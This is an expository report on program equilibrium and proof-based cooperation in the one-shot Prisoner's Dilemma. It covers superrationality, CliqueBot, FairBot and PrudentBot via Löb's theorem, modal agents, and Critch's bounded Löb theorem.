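# Formal and toy models of cooperation between agents who only model each other

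## The setting: players who choose programs or predict each other

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. It usually explains cooperation by assuming the players can talk, sign a contract, or meet again and repay each other for past behaviour. A smaller body of work, most of it since the 1980s, drops all of these assumptions and gives each player only a model of the other: the text of the other's decision procedure, a simulation of it, a proof about it, or a probability for what the other will do. The question is whether such a model is enough for two self-interested players to cooperate, and how good the model has to be.

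### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. The worked examples use a version in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. In each cell of the payoff table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
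|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting gets Row 1 more either way, so uncertainty about Column makes no difference. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row expects 3q − 1 from cooperating and 3q from defecting. In game theory terms, defection strictly dominates cooperation.

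A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who cooperates with any positive probability gains by lowering it, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it gives each player 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and is Pareto-optimal, which means no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.

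### The argument from similarity

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces an old argument for cooperating anyway to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, and adds that Rapoport did not press it strongly. The argument is that each player knows the other is rational and faces the same table, so Column will reach the same conclusion as Row. This rules out the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Row is left to choose between 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and so should cooperate.

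In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, Hofstadter (1985) called players who reason this way superrational. He compared them to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. He also tried the game on twenty friends, playing for real money. Each sent him a single choice, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which applied against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid $3 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Of the first seven answers he recounts, five were D and two were C, one of them chosen by a coin toss.

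One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, explained that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does", so he might as well treat the other letters as fixed. Someone who argues from dominance holds Column's choice fixed and compares 3 with 2, then 0 with −1, while someone who argues from similarity lets Column's choice vary with Row's and compares 2 with 0. They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether Row has a reason to act on a link between the two choices when neither causes the other.

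Fourny (2017) connects this with Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or take a second box as well, and a predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. People who take both boxes treat their choice as independent of the predictor's earlier action, which Fourny identifies with Nash's way of reasoning. People who take only the closed box reject that independence.

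Another weakness of the argument is that similarity shows at most that the choices will match. Two players who both find the dominance argument convincing are also alike, and they get 0 each. To reach cooperation, Row has to treat the common answer as still open and then pick the better of the two matching outcomes. Hofstadter thought ideal reasoners would see this, but most of his friends, whom he considered about equally bright, did not. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues say in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that it is controversial, "to say the least", whether knowledge of similar mental abilities is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) also calls the argument controversial and cites a sympathetic treatment by Davis and a long rebuttal by Binmore.

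### Programs in place of players

Howard avoided the dispute by studying programs instead of asking what rational people would do. He credits K. G. Binmore with the initial idea of imagining players who wear their Gödel numbers, which encode the whole text of their programs, on their foreheads. When his paper was about to go to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same main result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept and defined it formally in *Program Equilibrium*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing it.

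The construction goes as follows.

1. Take an ordinary game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma with the table above.
2. Each player writes a program in an agreed language and submits it without seeing the other's.
3. A computer runs both programs. Each can read the other's text as well as its own, and each outputs an action, or a probability for each action.
4. The players receive whatever the original table gives for those actions.

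In the program game, the players choose the programs of step 2. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game. U₁(p₁, p₂) is player 1's expected payoff when the players submit p₁ and p₂. The pair is a program equilibrium if no other program p₁′ makes U₁(p₁′, p₂) greater than U₁(p₁, p₂), and the same holds for player 2. Every program must also halt against any opponent. Tennenholtz ensures this with a language that has no loops, and Howard with a limit on running time.

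The payoff table is unchanged, and defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating against any given action of the opponent. But the dominance argument does not extend to programs, because the opponent's action may now depend on the text its program reads. A player who submits a different program may therefore face a different action.

### CliqueBot

The simplest program to exploit this compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each arrived at it. Howard called it MIRROR, but this report uses Barasz and colleagues' name for it, CliqueBot.

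A program can check whether its opponent is identical to it without storing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. In Tennenholtz's language, a program can compare the two submitted files directly. Howard shows that a program can also do the check without this feature, using a technique programmers call quining. The program stores its first part as quoted text, then checks that the opponent consists of that text followed by the same text in quotation marks. His appendix includes a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

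Here is how CliqueBot fares against itself and two trivial programs, DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

| Row's program | against CliqueBot | against DefectBot | against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **CooperateBot** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium. If Row switches to any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both worse than the 2 Row gets by staying with CliqueBot. The same goes for Column, so neither player gains by switching. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only with its copy, which cooperates back.

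Two DefectBots form an equilibrium as well, since no program can get more than 0 out of DefectBot. Access to source code adds a cooperative equilibrium and leaves the bad one standing. In a mixed population the cooperative program still does better. Howard imagined five copies of each, all of which play one another once. With the common table, each CliqueBot collects 2 from each of its four copies and 0 from the five DefectBots, for a total of 8, while each DefectBot collects 0. (In Howard's own table mutual defection pays 1, and the totals are 13 and 9.)

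One could object that two copies of one program are a single player, so there is no dilemma to solve. Howard answers that a program could compare only the subroutine each side uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs could then recognise each other while differing in everything else, so he counts them as separate individuals, like twins. Another objection is that such programs cooperate only in the way that relatives cooperate because they share genes. Howard replies that one can write two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other, although neither recognises itself.

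Howard seems too generous in thinking that his model made Rapoport's argument "completely clear". In the program game, Row's program directly affects Column's action because Column's program reads it. Nagel's objection therefore doesn't apply, and even an orthodox player who cares only about consequences would submit CliqueBot if they expected the other player to do so. The model shows that recognition can support cooperation, but not whether similarity would do the same for players who cannot inspect each other.

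### Which outcomes program equilibria can reach

Program equilibria can produce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved what economists call a folk theorem, after a family of results on repeated games. It uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the common table this is 0, because the opponent can always defect. The theorem says that if the players can produce an outcome by randomising independently, and it gives each of them at least their minimax payoff, then some program equilibrium produces it.

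The proof generalises CliqueBot. Every player submits the same program text, which lists each player's part in the target outcome and the punishment that holds that player's payoff to the floor. Each program plays its part if all the texts match, and if one text differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it.

The theorem also allows unequal equilibria. Suppose both players submit the same program, which has Row always cooperate and Column cooperate half the time. Row's expected payoff is 0.5 and Column's is 2.5. Row would prefer an even split, but if Row submits any other program, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 0, so this is also an equilibrium.

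Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, removed the restriction to independent randomising for two-player games with finitely many actions. Their players choose commitment devices that respond to each other, much as programs respond to each other's text, and each player can still play the original game without any commitment. For example, suppose each side can fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get 0 each. With independent randomising, the highest equal payoff is 3⅛ each on average. If a shared coin toss decides who gives way, each side gets 5 on average.

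The players can generate the shared coin toss themselves. Each device carries a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum picks the outcome. If one player draws their number uniformly at random, the result is also uniform, and the other player cannot bias it. In the common table, players can reach every average payoff that a shared coin allows by randomising independently, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3 whatever the other does.

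These theorems establish which outcomes can be stable, but not how two players would settle on the same one, which is a serious problem if the players cannot talk. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine the two doing so without communicating.

### Two difficulties

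CliqueBot has an acute form of that problem. Howard points out that if one copy contains a few extra spaces, the two programs no longer recognise each other. They then get 0 each instead of the 2 each that identical copies would get, even though they do the same thing for the same reason. Barasz and colleagues describe a population of such programs as a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved texts would help somewhat, but the programmer would have to work out in advance which programs to trust. Howard's variant compares only the Prisoner's Dilemma subroutine, so it tolerates differences elsewhere, but that part must still match exactly. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle". They turn to programs that run the opponent, because such programs respond in the same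 way to any two opponents that behave the same.

The other difficulty is that simulating the opponent may never finish. A program that simulates how its opponent would play against it, then copies that action, works against DefectBot or CooperateBot. But when two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, so neither ever reaches an action.

A time limit helps only if one program is faster than the other. Howard imagines a fast program that always has time to compute what a slow one will do, and then copies its move. The slow program is then in the position of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, and does best to cooperate.

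Kalai and colleagues note that commitments to respond to the other player's action can also fail to determine a single outcome. If both players commit to match the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent with the commitments. If one commits to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome is consistent. The devices in their paper therefore respond to the opponent's device and never to its action. Later authors found that a program can respond to behaviour without the regress by searching for a proof that the opponent cooperates, or by simulating the opponent but stopping at random with a small probability.

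### Acausal trade and the kinds of evidence

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other and act only on their models of each other. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, possibly without direct evidence that the other exists. Acausal trade is broader than superrationality because the agents need not be similar or share goals. Each agent has to estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists and would reciprocate, whereas in a program game each program can read its partner's full text.

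Different kinds of work on these questions support different conclusions. A theorem about programs that search for proofs or simulate each other establishes what those programs do against every opponent it covers, but not whether anyone would write them. Existence theorems show that agents can predict each other without contradiction, though they may give no practical way to compute the predictions. An equilibrium concept identifies the outcomes that are stable if players take a certain view of how their choices are related, so it can convince only people who accept that view. Computer models of populations show which strategies spread under the modeller's chosen payoffs and rules. Tournaments show which programs people and language models write, and how those programs perform against the other entries.

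## Programs that cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation

A program can prove what another program will do without running it. DefectBot's text, for example, is enough to prove that it defects. Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that read the opponent's text, look for a proof of what the opponent will do, and choose their action based on the result. Unlike CliqueBot, such programs can cooperate with opponents whose text differs from their own.

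The simplest of them is FairBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. The proofs use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because one can encode any program's text as a number, which turns claims about the program's output into claims about numbers. FairBot has to refer to its own text, which it does by quining, as CliqueBot can.

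FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and in that case the opponent does. It therefore defects against DefectBot, though it cooperates with CooperateBot.

It is harder to see what two FairBots do against each other. Mutual cooperation fits their definitions, since each cooperates because there is a proof that the other does, but mutual defection seems to fit equally well, since there would then be no proof of cooperation to find.

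Barasz and colleagues trace FairBot to a 2010 LessWrong post by cousin_it, whom *Is there only one FairBot?* identifies as Vladimir Slepnev. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev offered a proof that two such programs cooperate, but warned that he had studied the logic for only four days and that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete. His conclusion was right, and Barasz and colleagues credit him with the first proof, from an unpublished draft. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of their paper by the same six people, dates that draft to 2012.

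### Löb's theorem

The proof needs a symbol for provability. □P means "PA has a proof of P". This is itself a statement of arithmetic, because a proof is a finite text that one can encode as a number and check mechanically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out the rules for this symbol in a system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Three of them matter here, with → for "if … then":

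- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P.
- PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
- PA proves □P → □□P. If P has a proof, then PA can prove that it has one.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it also proves P, even though □P → P means only that P is true if PA proves it. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to saying that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

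In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable or independent, meaning that the system can neither prove nor refute it (Bailitis 2024, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*). Löb's theorem answered the question in 1955 by showing that the sentence is provable.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains the proof with a sentence that means, in effect, "if this sentence is provable, then I am Santa Claus". For any statement P, the diagonal lemma, a standard result, gives a sentence L that PA can prove equivalent to □L → P. The proof starts by assuming that PA proves □P → P.

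1. Suppose that L has a proof. By the third rule, PA can also prove that L has a proof.
2. L says that if L has a proof, then P. Combining this with step 1 gives a proof of P. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption PA proves □P → P, so it proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is what L says, so PA has now proved L.
5. By the first rule, PA proves □L.
6. From steps 3 and 5, PA proves P.

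The argument uses the assumption only at step 3. PA cannot prove that "I am Santa Claus" is true if provable, so the argument for that sentence stops at step 2.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

The proof is two lines long if both players submit the same text. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. PA proves □A → A by FairBot's definition, so PA proves A by Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this version of the proof.

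Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two players are identical here, and they give a second proof that does not use it. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two implementations with different texts. A is now the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B is the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. The symbol ∧ means "and". PA proves each of these lines:

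1. □A → B, and □B → A.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. A ∧ B.

Line 1 holds by definition, because each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Line 2 joins the two halves of line 1. Line 3 holds because a proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part. Line 4 follows from lines 3 and 2 and has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. The theorem then gives line 5. Since PA proves that both programs cooperate, each program's search succeeds, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

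This argument does not rely on comparing the text of the two programs. As LaVictoire and colleagues point out, a FairBot written in BASIC would cooperate with one written as a formula of recursion theory.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If Row switches to another program, Column's FairBot cooperates only if Row's program does, so Row can get 2, 0 or −1 but never 3.

Gödel's theorem helps explain why mutual defection is impossible, although it looked as consistent as mutual cooperation. Take a single FairBot text again, and let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. Suppose PA could not prove A. Then adding "not A" to PA's axioms would give a consistent theory. This enlarged theory would prove that FairBot defects against itself, so that FairBot found no proof of A, and so that PA has no proof of A. It would also prove that if PA has no proof of A, then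 the enlarged theory is consistent. It would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. So PA does prove A, and the FairBots cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues remark that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes, since FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate and defects by default. Suppose instead that two programs each defect if they find a proof that their opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. PA proves "if there is a proof that both defect, then both defect", so by Löb's theorem both defect. In both cases, Löb's theorem leads to the action that the programs take on finding a proof, whether that is cooperation or defection.

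### FairBots that use different axioms

The two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that there is a common theory for which Löb's theorem holds, that both FairBots' theories prove everything the common theory proves, and that the common theory can prove that they do. If the common theory proves "A and B", then both FairBots' theories prove it too, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. This implication can itself be proved in the common theory, which gives line 4 of the argument above. By Löb's theorem, the common theory then proves "A and B", so both FairBots cooperate.

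The two theories may even contradict each other. Suppose one FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and another searches in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate with each other, because PA itself can serve as the common theory.

The condition guarantees that the FairBots cooperate with each other, but not that they are safe against other programs. The axiom that PA is inconsistent is false, so a FairBot that uses it can prove false statements. A program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise could exploit this FairBot. The FairBot would prove in its own theory that the program cooperates, and would cooperate while the program defected. To be unexploitable, each FairBot needs to use a sound theory.

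### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues object to seeing this as decency towards a trusting partner, because they think it is too tempting to treat such programs as people. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly will not. Formally, the virus is a CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its host, yet nobody would cooperate with it by infecting their friends. The example works because nobody cares about viruses. If Row cared about the other side, the payoffs would be different and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

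PrudentBot is their improvement on FairBot. It cooperates only if the opponent passes both of these tests:

- Cooperation test: PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- DefectBot test: PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The cooperation test makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. The DefectBot test screens out opponents that cooperate unconditionally.

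The DefectBot test needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that FairBot defects. The same reasoning applies to PrudentBot, which also cooperates only after finding a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates.

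FairBot and PrudentBot therefore both pass the DefectBot test, and only the cooperation test remains. That test is the same as FairBot's rule, so the five-line argument applies again and shows that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the DefectBot test, and against DefectBot, which fails the cooperation test. With the common table, the payoffs are as follows.

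| Row's program | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If PrudentBot used plain PA for the DefectBot test, it would defect against FairBot and against itself, because PA cannot prove that either of them defects against DefectBot. Using a theory stronger than PA+1 for this test makes PrudentBot cooperate with more programs, and it is just as safe because the cooperation test does not change. One such theory is PA+2, which adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. PA+2 can prove that a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot. PA+1 cannot, because the proof requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. The standard PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, while a PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the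 DefectBot test cooperates with it.

### Modal agents and how to compute their matches

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about the opponent's actions against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot have rank 0 because their definitions don't refer to any simpler agents. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its action also depends on what can be proved about the opponent's action against DefectBot.

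Each modal agent has a formula in which every statement about the opponent stands inside a box. For an opponent X, with ↔ for "exactly when" and ¬ for "not", the formulas are:

- FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).
- PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → X defects against DefectBot).

The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses "PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot" in terms of PA alone. PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that its own consistency, written ¬□⊥, implies the statement.

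Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas of two modal agents determine what they do against each other, whatever else their texts contain. A modal agent also treats any two opponents alike if PA can prove that they always act the same way. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its exact copy but defects against a reworded one.

The outcome of a match is also easy to compute using an imaginary chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □P is true at a world exactly when P is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥. World 0 thus represents the false supposition that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. If all these theories are consistent, the actual result of a match is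 the one that holds at every sufficiently high world.

The method has four steps.

1. Write down both players' formulas for the match, and the formulas for any matches against third parties that they mention.
2. At world 0, count every boxed statement as true and work out each player's action.
3. At each following world, count a boxed statement as true if its content was true at all lower worlds, and work out the actions again.
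4. Stop when every boxed statement has the same truth value at two neighbouring worlds. The actions there are the result.

Step 4 is safe because a boxed statement can change from true to false on the way up but never from false to true. Once a whole step passes without a change, the next step repeats the same calculation.

Here is FairBot against itself, again as FairBot₁ and FairBot₂.

| World | □(FairBot₂ cooperates) | □(FairBot₁ cooperates) | FairBot₁ | FairBot₂ |
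|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | true | cooperates | cooperates |
| **1** | true | true | cooperates | cooperates |
| **2 and above** | true | true | cooperates | cooperates |

Both boxed statements are true at world 0 because there are no lower worlds, so both programs cooperate there. That makes the boxed statements true at world 1, so both programs cooperate there too, and by induction they cooperate at every world.

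The match between PrudentBot and CooperateBot takes longer to settle. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone at every world, so the cooperation test always succeeds. The DefectBot test succeeds at a world if the statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is true at all lower worlds.

| World | Is PA consistent? | "If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | PrudentBot |
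|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | no | true | passes | passes | cooperates |
| **1** | yes | false | passes | passes | cooperates |
| **2** | yes | false | passes | fails | defects |
| **3 and above** | yes | false | passes | fails | defects |

At world 0 the conditional is true only because its "if" part is false. At world 1 it is false, because PA is consistent and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. The DefectBot test depends only on lower worlds, so it first fails at world 2. PrudentBot defects from there on and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets −1.

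The table also gives the theory needed to prove the result. PA proves what is true at every world, and PA+n proves what is true from world n upwards. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from world 2 upwards, so proving that it defects requires PA+2.

According to Arbital's *provability logic*, an algorithm can settle statements of this kind, which contain no unspecified parts, in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the statement's length. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes the matches. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* explains how the same chains of worlds also help with a different route to cooperation, through a result called Payor's lemma.

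### Why PrudentBot has to ask about a third party

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot, a program that is not in the game. It needs a check of this kind because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, no rank-0 modal agent can both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

If a rank-0 agent X and FairBot cooperate with each other, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so such a proof exists. PA can verify this proof, and can therefore prove that FairBot cooperates with X. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Because X has rank 0, its action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards X, so X acts the same way towards both.

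The theorem allows some rank-0 agents to cooperate with their own copies and defect against CooperateBot. One example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's cooperation is provable in PA+1 but not in PA. The chain of worlds shows that this program cooperates with itself and defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot. However, it and FairBot defect against each other. The forum post *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes an agent that uses a weak and a strong proof system and consults no third party. According to the post, this agent cooperates with itself and with some FairBots and defects against CooperateBot. If each proof system is PA or one of its extensions PA+n, the theorem rules out mutual cooperation between this agent and the standard FairBot.

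### Obstacles to calling any agent optimal

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs in the payoff table, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues hoped to find a weaker kind of optimality among modal agents only, but found three obstacles.

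Modal agents can also reward and punish arbitrary behaviour. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program exactly when PA can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0.

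Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice, since one should not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. This argument is less convincing for other programs that punish. Someone who disapproves of exploiting CooperateBot could write a program that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with both it and CooperateBot. Against that program, FairBot gets 2 and PrudentBot gets 0. Which is the better choice depends on which opponents people write, which the theorems do not address.

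JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove that JustBot and FairBot always take the same action, so every modal agent treats them alike and none can exploit JustBot. But a program that is not a modal agent can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else. A standard based only on matches between modal agents would therefore rate JustBot as highly as FairBot, although only FairBot is safe against all programs.

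The last obstacle is that a modal agent's predictive power is finite. The simplest version of a program called WaitFairBot cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound, it is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. FairBot would need a proof in PA that WaitFairBot cooperates, which would include a proof that PA is consistent. FairBot therefore defects, and WaitFairBot defects as a result.

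A FairBot that searches in PA+1 does cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but not with the next version, whose rule uses PA+1 in place of PA. There is a version for every theory PA+n. Barasz and colleagues state, with only a sketch of the proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with any sufficiently high version. CooperateBot reaches it with every version, but only because it cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

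The three obstacles do not prove that a useful definition of optimality is impossible, and Barasz and colleagues list it as an open problem.

### From unlimited proof search to real programs

FairBot as defined here cannot be run in practice, because if no proof exists, its unlimited search never ends and it never gets to defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore define their agents as formulas of arithmetic, and LaVictoire and colleagues describe them as programs with access to an oracle, an idealised device that determines whether a statement is provable. The Haskell program computes the outcome of a match from two modal formulas that someone has already written down. It does not supply such an oracle, and a working FairBot would have to handle any text an opponent submitted.

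A runnable version must stop searching for proofs at some maximum length. Both versions of the paper say that the results still hold if this limit is large enough, because Löb's theorem has counterparts for proofs of limited length. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch reports proving such a counterpart and concludes that FairBots' cooperation does not depend on infinite computing power.

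Even with a limit on the proof search, each program needs a perfectly reliable copy of the other's text and perhaps an intractably long computation. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet". They see only the slightest analogy between the programs' access to each other's text and people's ability to read each other. The model may fit governments and corporations better, they say, but applying it to them would not be straightforward either. They think the theorems show that an approach to decisions that cooperates in such cases is possible, but not that it is practical.

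The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an easy case because it has one obvious outcome for both programs to try to prove. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot still have to agree on which one to aim for, and proof search does not settle that. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue that the outcomes of even single games between programs that read each other's code remain counterintuitive and poorly understood.

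## What changes when proof searches have a length limit

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a FairBot that can run on a real computer because its search has a limit. Given a proof budget k, it checks whether any text of up to k characters is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects if it finds none. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, measures proofs in characters because even a three-line proof can contain a line too long for any computer to store.

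With a small length limit, a proof search can't prove even obvious facts. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that no 10-character proof can show that DefectBot defects, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty. Similarly, DupocBot defects against CooperateBot until the length limit k is large enough for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

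When DupocBot plays its own copy, both programs cooperate once k is large enough. Critch proved this with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which he published as a preprint in 2016 and in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. The result is surprising because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it looks as if both searches must run out. Critch and his co-authors put this case to about 100 computer science students and faculty at several talks, and after five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% expected both programs to defect.

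### Löb's theorem with a budget

The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem ignores how long its proofs are. With a budget, each step has a cost:

- Joining a proof of "if P, then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q. Its length is the sum of the two lengths plus a constant.
- A proof that something holds for every k becomes a proof for one particular k by adding a line that states k. In binary this takes about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2.
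- If P has a proof of at most n characters, then another proof, of at most E(n) characters, shows that it does. Critch calls E the proof expansion function. He expects E(n) to be at most a constant times n in practice, because a computer can check a well-designed proof in time proportional to its length.

The proof system must also be able to express every computable function and to use abbreviations, so that a long expression counts only once.

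Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable length limit f(k). Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Suppose also that f(k) grows faster than E(c lg k) for every constant c. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) only has to grow faster than every constant multiple of lg k.

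The proof uses another length limit, g(k), which grows faster than lg k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). If E(n) is proportional to n and f(k) = k, then g(k) = √k works. As in the ordinary proof, a version of the diagonal lemma supplies a self-referring sentence, here L(k), which means "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Then a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters shows that it has one.
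2. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k), because L(k) says that p(k) follows. Its length is g(k) + E(g(k)) plus a few multiples of lg k, which is less than f(k) when k is large.
3. By assumption, p(k) is true if it has a proof that short. So the system proves, for all large k, that if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). But this is L(k) itself.
4. Steps 1 to 3 make up one proof that covers every large k, so its length is fixed. Applying it to a particular k adds only about lg k characters. For large k the total is below g(k), so L(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters.
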